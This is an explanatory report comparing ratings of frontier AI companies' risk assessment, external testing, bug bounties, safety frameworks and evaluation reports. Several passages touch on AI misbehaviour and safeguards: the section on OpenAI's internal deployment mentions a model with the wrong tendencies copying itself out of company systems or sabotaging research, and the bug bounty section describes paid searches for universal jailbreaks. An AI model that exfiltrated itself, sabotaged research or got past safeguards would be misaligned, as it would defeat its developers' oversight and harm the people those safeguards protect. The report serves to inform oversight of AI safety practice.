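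An old trial is weaker evidence about a new model the more the models have changed since. A trial with Opus 4.6 is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.7 if the two have similar biology capabilities. Anthropic judged them roughly similar in cyber capability and alignment. The change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro is larger. Trials with human participants are also slow to organize, and companies now release models every few months, so I expect the row to stay mostly blank even for companies that take such trials seriously.

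Google DeepMind did run one controlled study with people on Gemini models in this series, which the institute filed under manipulation. It measured how far the model could change participants' beliefs compared with a non-AI method. In the strongest result, the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as with the non-AI method, and the result for Gemini 3 Pro was about the same. The study does not count as an uplift trial because it tested what the model can do to people rather than what it helps them do, but it shows that a company can test a current flagship model with human participants.

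The row for independent review is even emptier, with "Not Mentioned" entered for all nine companies. Staff wanted to know who the reviewers were, whether they could see the underlying data and logs, and whether the company published their findings unredacted. The scale requires independent review for an A, so no company could have earned that grade in this edition.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require something close to this from large developers. Starting in 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year. The company may pay the auditor, but it can't tie the payment to the outcome, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor decides whether the company met its obligations under the law, including those about its safety framework. This is narrower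 than what the institute is looking for, because a company could run every test it promised and still have chosen weak tests.

### External testing in detail

There is much more evidence on external testing, largely because the survey includes questions about it. This table combines the survey answers with what staff found in system cards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
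| Longest continuous access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Deepest access | Pre-release versions, with written reasoning visible | Version without refusal training or filters, with written reasoning visible to testers who need it | Model with safety filters off | Version without refusal training or filters |
| Limits on use | Not stated | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped |
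| Payment | Not stated | Offered to all testers; some decline | Yes | Not stated |
| Who may publish | Testers, after company review | Depends on the tester and on when it ran the tests | The company publishes its own summary | Not stated |
| Final say over system-card text | Not stated | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Not stated |
| Finished before broad internal use? | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |

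Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing. xAI's system card does not describe any, and staff found no public mention of it for the other three companies. One of them, Mistral, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company has tried and failed to find evaluators.

OpenAI named the most testers for a single model, including the British and American governments' AI institutes, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the security firm Irregular. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had early access to GPT-5.5 but decided not to test it directly, citing limited capacity and a longer-running project with OpenAI on automated research and loss of control. Meta listed eight organizations, but four of them helped with biosecurity work such as designing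 experiments and interpreting results, which is not quite the same as testing the model. Google DeepMind named three. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only Britain's AI Security Institute, and one reviewer called its external footprint "minimal."

The survey lists five levels of technical access for testers. The lowest is the product as an ordinary customer gets it. The second removes the product's filters, and the third also removes the model's refusal training. At the fourth level, testers can retrain the model freely, and at the fifth they can read and change its internal workings. OpenAI and Meta reported the third level and Google DeepMind the second, so Google DeepMind's testers may have run into refusals unrelated to what the model could do. No company reported the top two levels, although the EU's code mentions access to a model's internal activity as an example of what outside evaluators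 might need.

Two or three weeks of access is not very long either. Testers have to learn the model's quirks, build the tools they need and work within a cap on queries, and the company may be changing the model meanwhile. OpenAI, for example, gave its testers early versions as well as final release candidates.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, and some decline. It listed the two government institutes and METR, but not Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, as having no financial ties to it. It also gives testers free credits to use its models, and does not regard these credits as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time and checks their independence beforehand. Both companies said payment never depends on the results.

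The Future of Life Institute considers testers less independent if the developer pays them, and a firm that hopes for repeat business does have a reason to please the developer. But testing is expensive, and if developers could not pay for it, only governments and groups with outside funding could do it. The Illinois law is more practical, since it allows the company to pay as long as the fee does not depend on what the auditor concludes. The survey's wording shows how hard it is to define independence. One question was whether the company had commissioned "independent" organizations, defined as having no financial or governance ties to it. Google DeepMind answered yes and, in the next answer, said that it pays them.

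Once an OpenAI model is public, outsiders can test it and publish what they like. Results from testing before release fall under a confidentiality agreement, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI pointed out that METR had published work under these terms and had written that it "did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the company's review. Some findings, including some of the government institutes' work, remain private because the testers prefer it.

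The company decides what goes into the system card. OpenAI either agrees on excerpts with the external testers or writes its own summary, which they can check for factual errors, but it has the final say. Google DeepMind publishes only a high-level summary and also has the final say. No company chose the survey's stronger option, which is to promise in advance to publish an independently written report in full. Readers of a system card therefore usually see the testers' findings in wording the company approved, and have to look for a separate publication by the tester to learn more.

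OpenAI answered that its external tests finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams at the company were already using the model in their normal work. In another answer, it wrote that internal use also needs considering once a model reaches "High" cyber capability, because a model with enough autonomy and the wrong tendencies might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber capability. It justified going ahead by saying that it saw no evidence of those tendencies or of the necessary autonomy, and it described a system that monitors the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning. These grounds may be enough, but the external testers had not finished checking the model when broad internal use began.

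In its summary, the institute wrongly calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing. Meta also answered the question, saying its tests were complete before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left it blank. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the index but was one of the least informative companies about external testing, with published answers to only two of the six questions. OpenAI answered all six, even though one of its answers was awkward.

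### Bug bounties

The bug bounty indicator focuses on ways to make a model misbehave rather than on ordinary software flaws. Anthropic runs a private program that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of dangerous questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one that worked on all five of its biological test questions, in a program for GPT-5.5 that ran from April 23 to June 22, 2026. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google's program is open to almost anyone, pays up to $20,000 and gives researchers more control over when they disclose a flaw.

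Meta's bug bounty program pays up to $30,000, but the grading sheet describes it as restricted to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. In its list of company highlights, the institute still praises Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors," which the grading sheet doesn't support. xAI explicitly excludes model behavior and safety issues from its program, and staff found no public program for the remaining four companies.

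### The grades, and how they have changed

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), also had six indicators in this domain and gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a B.

| Company | Flagship model in Summer 2026 | Risk Assessment, December 2025 | Risk Assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | B | C+ |
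| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D | D- |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | D | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 | D | F |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | – | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, six did worse and only Meta improved. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), published when the institute released the December edition, described the top performers as widening their lead. Seven months later, all three had a C+ in Risk Assessment. The institute still names OpenAI as the leader in that domain, so the averages behind the three grades presumably differ, but it does not publish them.

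The lower grades do not necessarily mean that testing declined, and the institute does not say why they fell. The missing uplift trials could be part of the reason. But the panel relies mostly on judgment, one reviewer was new, and indicators have no fixed weight from one edition to the next. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more dangerous. Much the same set of tests could therefore have received a B in December and a C+ in July.

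The sheets contain little evidence of testing by the four failing companies. The panel also received a summary of Chinese regulation, according to which China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or specifies how to assess them. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The American companies therefore earned their better grades partly through information that the law now requires them to publish. This makes the Chinese companies' lack of disclosure easier to understand, but it doesn't mean their models were better tested, and the scale sets the same standard for every company.

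Several companies already had newer models than those in the table when the panel did its grading. In another domain of the same edition, staff used Stanford safety benchmark results for Grok 4.3, GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, all newer than the models in the Risk Assessment sheets. Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.7. The institute's introduction describes how a Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws, but the Risk Assessment grade is for Opus 4.7. In June, after staff had stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, reported on July 21 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 were also out. The Summer 2026 edition is still the latest, so none of these successors has a grade.

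### Can a campaigning group grade fairly?

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group, not a neutral observer. On its home page, it uses the slogan "Fighting for a human future", invites visitors to take action, and describes its policy advocacy in the United States and Europe. It openly states that the index is meant to create reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

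One indicator in the index gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. Another gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement, an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A company that tests its models carefully but disagrees with the letter would not get that credit.

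The two indicators, answering the survey and signing the statement, are among the ten in Information Sharing, not in Risk Assessment. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, the gap between full marks and nothing on these two would be worth 0.86 points in that domain and about 0.14 points in the overall score. That is too little to change the order at the top, where Anthropic has 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28. But Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, so Z.ai's fifth place could easily depend on these indicators. Z.ai was the only company whose leadership signed, yet it got a D in Information Sharing, while Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-.

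The survey affects Risk Assessment less directly. Most of what the panel knew about access, payment and publication at OpenAI and Google DeepMind came from the two companies' survey answers, and a company that did not respond had fewer chances to show what it does.

The panel partly answers the objection. The institute says it selected reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time. The reviewers, not the staff, decide the grades. But the institute picked them, and some are campaigners themselves. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Revanur runs an advocacy group. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether these reviewers graded more harshly than the rest.

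The published evidence is a better defense. It fills most of a report of more than 100 pages and consists largely of what the companies wrote themselves. Opinions about superintelligence don't change whether OpenAI finished its external tests before its staff widely used the model. The report's mistakes don't all lean in one direction either. It praises Meta for a bug bounty that Meta does not seem to have, but its summary gives Meta no credit for an answer the company did give. The institute's outlook could affect the choice of indicators and how harsh the grades are. A different panel could give Anthropic a B from the same evidence, but it would struggle to rank DeepSeek above Anthropic.

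Mistral made another complaint, telling Axios that the index penalizes developers who release their models' weights. It argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral has a point about the indicators, since none of the six in Risk Assessment gives credit for letting outsiders download a model and test it without permission. But openness does not explain Mistral's F, because Alibaba Cloud also failed and it keeps its flagship model's weights private. Testing before release is also more important for Mistral than for a company that can withdraw its model, because Mistral can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

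## What do SaferAI's ratings show about companies' written commitments to test and report?

SaferAI grades safety frameworks rather than test reports. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, has no score in SaferAI's main study because it has not published a framework. Twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling and colleagues name six others that made the same promise and did not keep it, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. Cohere, which ranks last in SaferAI's study, has published a framework, but these eight companies have not.

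### Where the 65 criteria come from

The criteria come from an AI risk-management framework that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues published in 2025. The framework combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with some that AI companies already used. In a post introducing it, SaferAI stressed that most risk management should happen before the final training run begins. The post also conceded that the framework was not yet "fully adequate", because SaferAI wanted people in AI to find it readable.

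Stelling and colleagues turned the framework into 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and which test results would trigger action.
- Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it keeps checking both the model and the safeguards.
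- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what outsiders learn.

SaferAI gives each criterion a checklist, and a weight based on its own judgment of the criterion's importance. Of the seven possible scores, 0% means the company does not mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, 25% means it gives limited information, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% means it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. SaferAI reserves 90% for excellent, comprehensive treatment and 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

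The study contains 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score, along with quotations from the company's framework and suggestions for improvement. This material totals more than 100,000 words.

### The "if-then" test

Much of the second dimension depends on the idea that a measured level of risk should trigger a measured level of protection. The imaginary company Alder's framework sets a trigger of 70% on the virus quiz, and SaferAI would call the quiz score a key risk indicator. Alder would also need a key control indicator, which measures how well its safeguards work. For example, it could promise that if a model reaches 70%, fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards will succeed.

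SaferAI also expects a company to justify pairing those two numbers. Alder would have to state the most risk it is willing to accept, such as a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. It would then have to explain why the risk from a model that scores 70%, behind safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, stays within that limit. If it couldn't get the safeguards to work that well, it should stop development or release until it could.

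Google DeepMind's framework, for example, is strong on one part of this test and weak on the others. One of its thresholds concerns automated AI research. If a model could substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates, Google DeepMind recommends much stronger security around the model's weights. It defines that security using levels from RAND, a research institute, which rank defenses by how capable an attacker they should stop. Its stated reason is that someone who stole such a model could use it to build even more powerful ones.

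SaferAI scores the framework as a whole, so its figures also cover Google DeepMind's other thresholds. For the "if" half, it gave the company 25% for thresholds described in words and 10% for those expressed in numbers. SaferAI objected that Google DeepMind mostly has a single threshold for each danger, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have several levels that call for different responses. It also objected that "historical rates" is vague. The previous version of the framework had specified a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate.

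The "then" half did much better. Google DeepMind got 75% for describing the security it would need and 50% for making that security measurable, where no company scored higher. But it got only 10% for describing how much risk it accepts, because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it. It also got 10% for its policy on pausing, according to the study's appendix. Readers of the framework can therefore learn how secure a dangerous model should be, but not how much risk would remain or what Google DeepMind would do if it fell short.

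OpenAI has one of the few numerical triggers, which sets its threshold for AI that improves itself at five times the 2024 speed of progress, sustained for several months. It also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse.

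### What do companies promise about testing?

The next table lists the criteria most relevant to evaluations, with scores from the study's appendix. It covers the five companies that appear in all four scorecards and shows the best score among the other seven.

| What SaferAI looks for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended search for unknown risks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% (Amazon) |
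| Thresholds described in words | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% (four companies) |
| Thresholds expressed in numbers | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% (Amazon, Magic) |
| Elicitation that matches what attackers could do | 75% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| Regular repeat testing | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% (Naver) |
| Allowance for improvements after training | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
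| Outside experts vet the test methods | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% (G42, Magic) |
| Outsiders repeat or run the tests | 50% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% (Amazon) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Sharing of results | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| No interference with outsiders' reports | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

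These criteria make up about a fifth of a company's overall score. SaferAI does not publish a subtotal for them, but applying its weights gives about 40% for Anthropic, 30% for OpenAI, 16% for Google DeepMind, 13% for Meta and 8% for xAI. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about ten points on these criteria, compared with one point overall, and more than half of the ten-point gap comes from the scores for regular repeat testing.

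Anthropic was the only company to get 100% on any criterion. It commits to repeating its evaluations at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power behind its models grows by a set amount. Naver, a South Korean company, promises a new round of tests every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Repeat testing matters because people find better tools and prompts after a model's release, so a result that was accurate in January may understate what the same model can do by June. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

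The row on unknown risks is nearly empty because companies commit to testing for dangers they have already listed, usually weapons, cyberattacks and some forms of loss of control. SaferAI wants companies to search separately for unlisted dangers before release. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI included a similar dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

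Companies write more about elicitation. OpenAI got 90% for describing several methods in detail. xAI got zero. Its system card for Grok 4.1 mentions tests with the safeguards removed, but its framework doesn't promise such tests, so xAI could drop them for its next model.

Companies promise narrower outside checks than the audit scores suggest. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran its virology tests on schedule without assessing the quality of the tests. OpenAI's commitments cover its security and the stress-testing of its safeguards, but not an audit of whether it follows its framework. G42, an Emirati company, promises an annual external audit of its compliance.

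Anthropic also has the strongest commitment to report results. It promises summaries for the public and its staff, fuller reports for its board, and notice to the US government if a model needs stronger protections than its basic level. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasons for its decision with each major release, but it doesn't promise to alert anyone if a model reaches its "Critical" level. Google DeepMind says only that it aims to inform governments in some cases, though in practice it does publish evaluation results.

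All twelve companies scored zero on the last row, which requires letting outside testers write their own reports without interference. This fits the survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's index, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said they keep the final say over what their system cards include about external tests.

Sharing results and not interfering with outsiders' reports together make up 1.25% of the overall score, so a company could promise to publish every evaluation in full, gain about one point and still rank near the bottom.

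### Overall scores

The study dates from 2025, and these are the scores after its revision in March 2026.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
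| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

Some frameworks scored low partly because they have a different purpose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize the risks of particular uses, not only catastrophic risks, so SaferAI's criteria suit their frameworks less well.

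Stelling and colleagues calculated the last row by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would get 51%, almost three times the median. They use this result to answer the complaint that they are asking for the impossible, since at least one company has already written each of these commitments.

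The argument is stronger for writing commitments than for keeping them. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises. Testing every three months is a much smaller burden for a company that rarely releases a model near the frontier than it would be for OpenAI.

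### Why did Anthropic and Google DeepMind fall?

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* counted any score above 4 out of 5 as strong. Every company scored far below that in the first ratings, from October 2024, and Chow reported that xAI did worst. The July 2025 ratings covered twelve companies, and the Future of Life Institute summarized the results as "weak to very weak" for all of them.

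Meta's score rose from 14% to 22% between the two editions, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Anthropic still came first with 35%, but its score and Google DeepMind's were lower than in 2024. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place.

These changes are weak evidence of whether the companies became more or less careful, because SaferAI changed its scale, its criteria and the evidence it accepted at the same time. Grading only frameworks probably lowered the ratings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which publish a great deal of safety research. For instance, Anthropic's 2022 work on open-ended red-teaming no longer counts, and the company now gets zero for searching for unknown risks. The discretionary wording throughout Google DeepMind's framework also counted against it. Meta and xAI now had frameworks to grade,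 since both published their first in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

Anthropic's framework had changed too, with a new version issued in May 2025, the month it released Claude 4. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported that month that Anthropic was quietly retreating from its safety commitments, and Stelling and colleagues cite his article as an example of changes close to a high-stakes release. A real weakening may therefore explain part of Anthropic's fall, but the two overall scores aren't enough to work out how much.

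Comparisons after July 2025 are more reliable because SaferAI has kept its method fixed since then. The scores had hardly changed by March 2026. Anthropic, Meta and xAI lost one or two points, and the scores for OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed the same.

Behind those small changes, two companies had rewritten their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to telling law enforcement immediately about certain threats. By August, it had changed much of this to things it "may" do. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version in August no longer had them.

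Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise, removed the names of the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the company's scores as a result. Its overall score may have held steady because the new version of its framework also improved in places. The framework is the only one in the study that covers all four dangers SaferAI suggests covering, including harmful manipulation.

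### The ratings since March 2026

The study's scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update and describe older commitments. Anthropic's date from May 2025, and in February 2026 the company replaced them with a version that dropped its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues criticize xAI and Google DeepMind for changing their frameworks without explanation, but they credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length.

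Such a retreat barely affects the overall score. The criterion on pausing makes up 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. Even if SaferAI had cut that score to zero, Anthropic would have lost less than two points and kept a clear lead over every company except OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute found in the summer edition of its index that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. It noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for this part of its index, so its findings are not fully independent of SaferAI's.

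### How much judgment goes into a score?

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria measure whether a commitment exists more than whether it is good. Alder would get credit for its 70% trigger even if a model could be dangerous at 50%. A company could also get credit for promising a third-party audit, then hire an auditor without the expertise or independence to do it properly. To detect either problem, SaferAI would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

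SaferAI also concedes that its scoring is subjective, since reasonable people could disagree about whether an ambiguous passage earns "partially addressed" (25%) or "moderately addressed" (50%). One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the results and discussed them with the others until few disagreements remained. This is a weaker check than the Stanford team's, in which two people scored each item separately, because SaferAI's reviewers started from a colleague's score.

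The study contains some inconsistent scores. For internal audit, G42 gets 10% in one passage, 25% in two others and 50% in the appendix. OpenAI's score for external audit is 50% in the text and 75% in the appendix. These discrepancies matter when comparing companies on a single criterion, but they have little effect on the ranking, because each audit criterion is worth only 2.5% of the total and the overall scores in the text and the appendix never differ by more than a point.

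Small changes in the wording of criteria can also have a large effect on scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is a score sheet with almost the same criteria as SaferAI's. It gives three of its five companies 90% for describing their thresholds in words and the other two 50%. In SaferAI's study, none of the twelve companies got more than 50%. The score sheet asks for thresholds for "most risks" and SaferAI asks for "all risks", which could explain part of the gap, as could the revisions companies made to their frameworks between the two assessments.

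G42's third place raises a different doubt, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anyone can read the quotations behind G42's scores, but a company advised by its future grader has an advantage in knowing what the grader wants. G42 scored 90% for its external audit and its management risk committee, which may show how easily a company can raise its score by adding the right paragraphs to its framework.

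### Do standards from aviation and nuclear power suit AI?

Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their safety practices, often by learning from accidents. They can also use records of past failures to estimate how likely another one is. AI companies have no comparable record for biological attacks or loss of control, so a score of 34% could reflect either bad risk management or an unsuitable standard.

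SaferAI says its standard is deliberately ambitious. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field, but argue that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also think the field's lack of experience is a reason for more planning, because some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first accident.

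The scores suggest that companies could meet some of SaferAI's criteria by copying existing practice, but not others. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis. Audits, risk committees and whistleblower protection don't require any breakthrough in the science of AI, yet most companies have not adopted them, at least in writing. Methods for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, however, may not exist yet.

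Some critics doubt that firm commitments are wise. Holden Karnofsky, who explained Anthropic's February 2026 revision, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues reply that flexibility is reasonable if companies use their frameworks to develop better methods, but that it makes the frameworks much less useful to outsiders who want to hold companies to their commitments.

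The disagreement is sharpest over clauses about competitors. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company had already released a similarly dangerous model without them, since its own model would then add little risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* identifies six companies that take competitors' models into account in this way, and says that measuring the risk a model adds is often appropriate because it shows how much difference the model makes. SaferAI marks such clauses down, which seems right for a published commitment. If each company may weaken its safeguards when another does, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them without any company breaking a promise.

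SaferAI's demand for an explicit limit on risk is harder to meet, but the reason for it is sound. A company that chooses its safeguards without stating a limit still accepts some level of risk, and outsiders can't tell what that level is or notice when it rises. A made-up probability would not solve this. SaferAI gives partial credit for a limit in words, such as a description of the disaster a company will not risk causing, for which Meta got 75%. No company got more than 10% for attaching a probability.

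## What did AI Lab Watch find in companies' evaluation reports?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, examined whether companies explain why their test results mean that a model is safe enough, a question that SaferAI's ratings leave open. He did most of this work in mid-2025, on his companion site AI Safety Claims Analysis and in a series of posts.

### The scorecard

The 2024 version of AI Lab Watch scored companies on subjects such as deployment, risk assessment, training, security and internal governance. Some readers pointed out that a company could lose points for releasing a model's weights even if it had assessed the risk well, and Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. Others thought Google had better security than Anthropic and OpenAI, which the scores did not reflect. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but said it was hard to capture with objective criteria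 and public information.

Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025 with seven categories, each containing criteria, which are actions a company could take. He scored the companies on each criterion, then combined the scores using weights for the criteria within each category and for the categories themselves. The weights reflect how important he thought at the time each criterion or category was for safety, and how much the evidence could reveal about it. These scores are from July 13, 2025.

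| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
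| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Under risk assessment, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to run dangerous-capability evaluations and human uplift trials, and to prepare ways to check whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high. Under sharing, he wanted them to publish information on incidents, risks and capabilities, except for some research on making models more capable.

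These two categories make up 35% of the total. On those alone, Anthropic would score 42%, OpenAI 32%, Google DeepMind 25% and xAI 7%, with the other three at 1% or less. OpenAI beat Google DeepMind on testing and disclosure, but Google DeepMind came second overall, mostly because it did more to support safety research.

### What does 44% mean?

Stein-Perlman did not feel great about the numbers, and according to the home page he endorsed "the words more than the numbers." One commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to score companies on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered him. Stein-Perlman told another commenter that the numbers contain a lot of real information that more cautious formats would lose. One of the site's designers said the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of a huge amount of text.

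Anthropic's score of 44% is the share of the available credit that Stein-Perlman thought the company had earned, and the scorecard has no pass mark. The score does not mean that Anthropic ran 44% of the necessary tests or that its models had a 44% chance of being safe.

If all seven categories counted equally, the companies would stay in the same order, with Anthropic at 26%, Google DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%. But the scores within the categories are judgment calls, like the weights, so OpenAI's three-point lead over Google DeepMind in risk assessment doesn't mean much.

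### From a test result to a safety claim

In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (September 2024), Stein-Perlman argued that good testing requires, among other things, a safety buffer. A company should set its trigger below the level it considers dangerous, in case its elicitation is weak or people later find better ways to use the model. If danger really begins at 70% on Alder's virus quiz, and better prompting could add 15 points, Alder should set its trigger at 55%. Its model scored 58%, so it would already have crossed that trigger.

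*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on June 9, 2025, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results showed that a model was safe. It also argued that the companies were underestimating their models' capabilities through poor elicitation, and that outsiders could not tell by how much.

His biological example was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said o3 approached the maximum score on one, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It did not say how it reached that conclusion from the scores, or what score would have changed it.

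OpenAI could still have been right, since a human uplift trial might have shown that o3 couldn't guide a novice through laboratory work. But OpenAI did not make that argument for o3. If elicitation was weak, the true scores would be even higher, which would make OpenAI's position worse.

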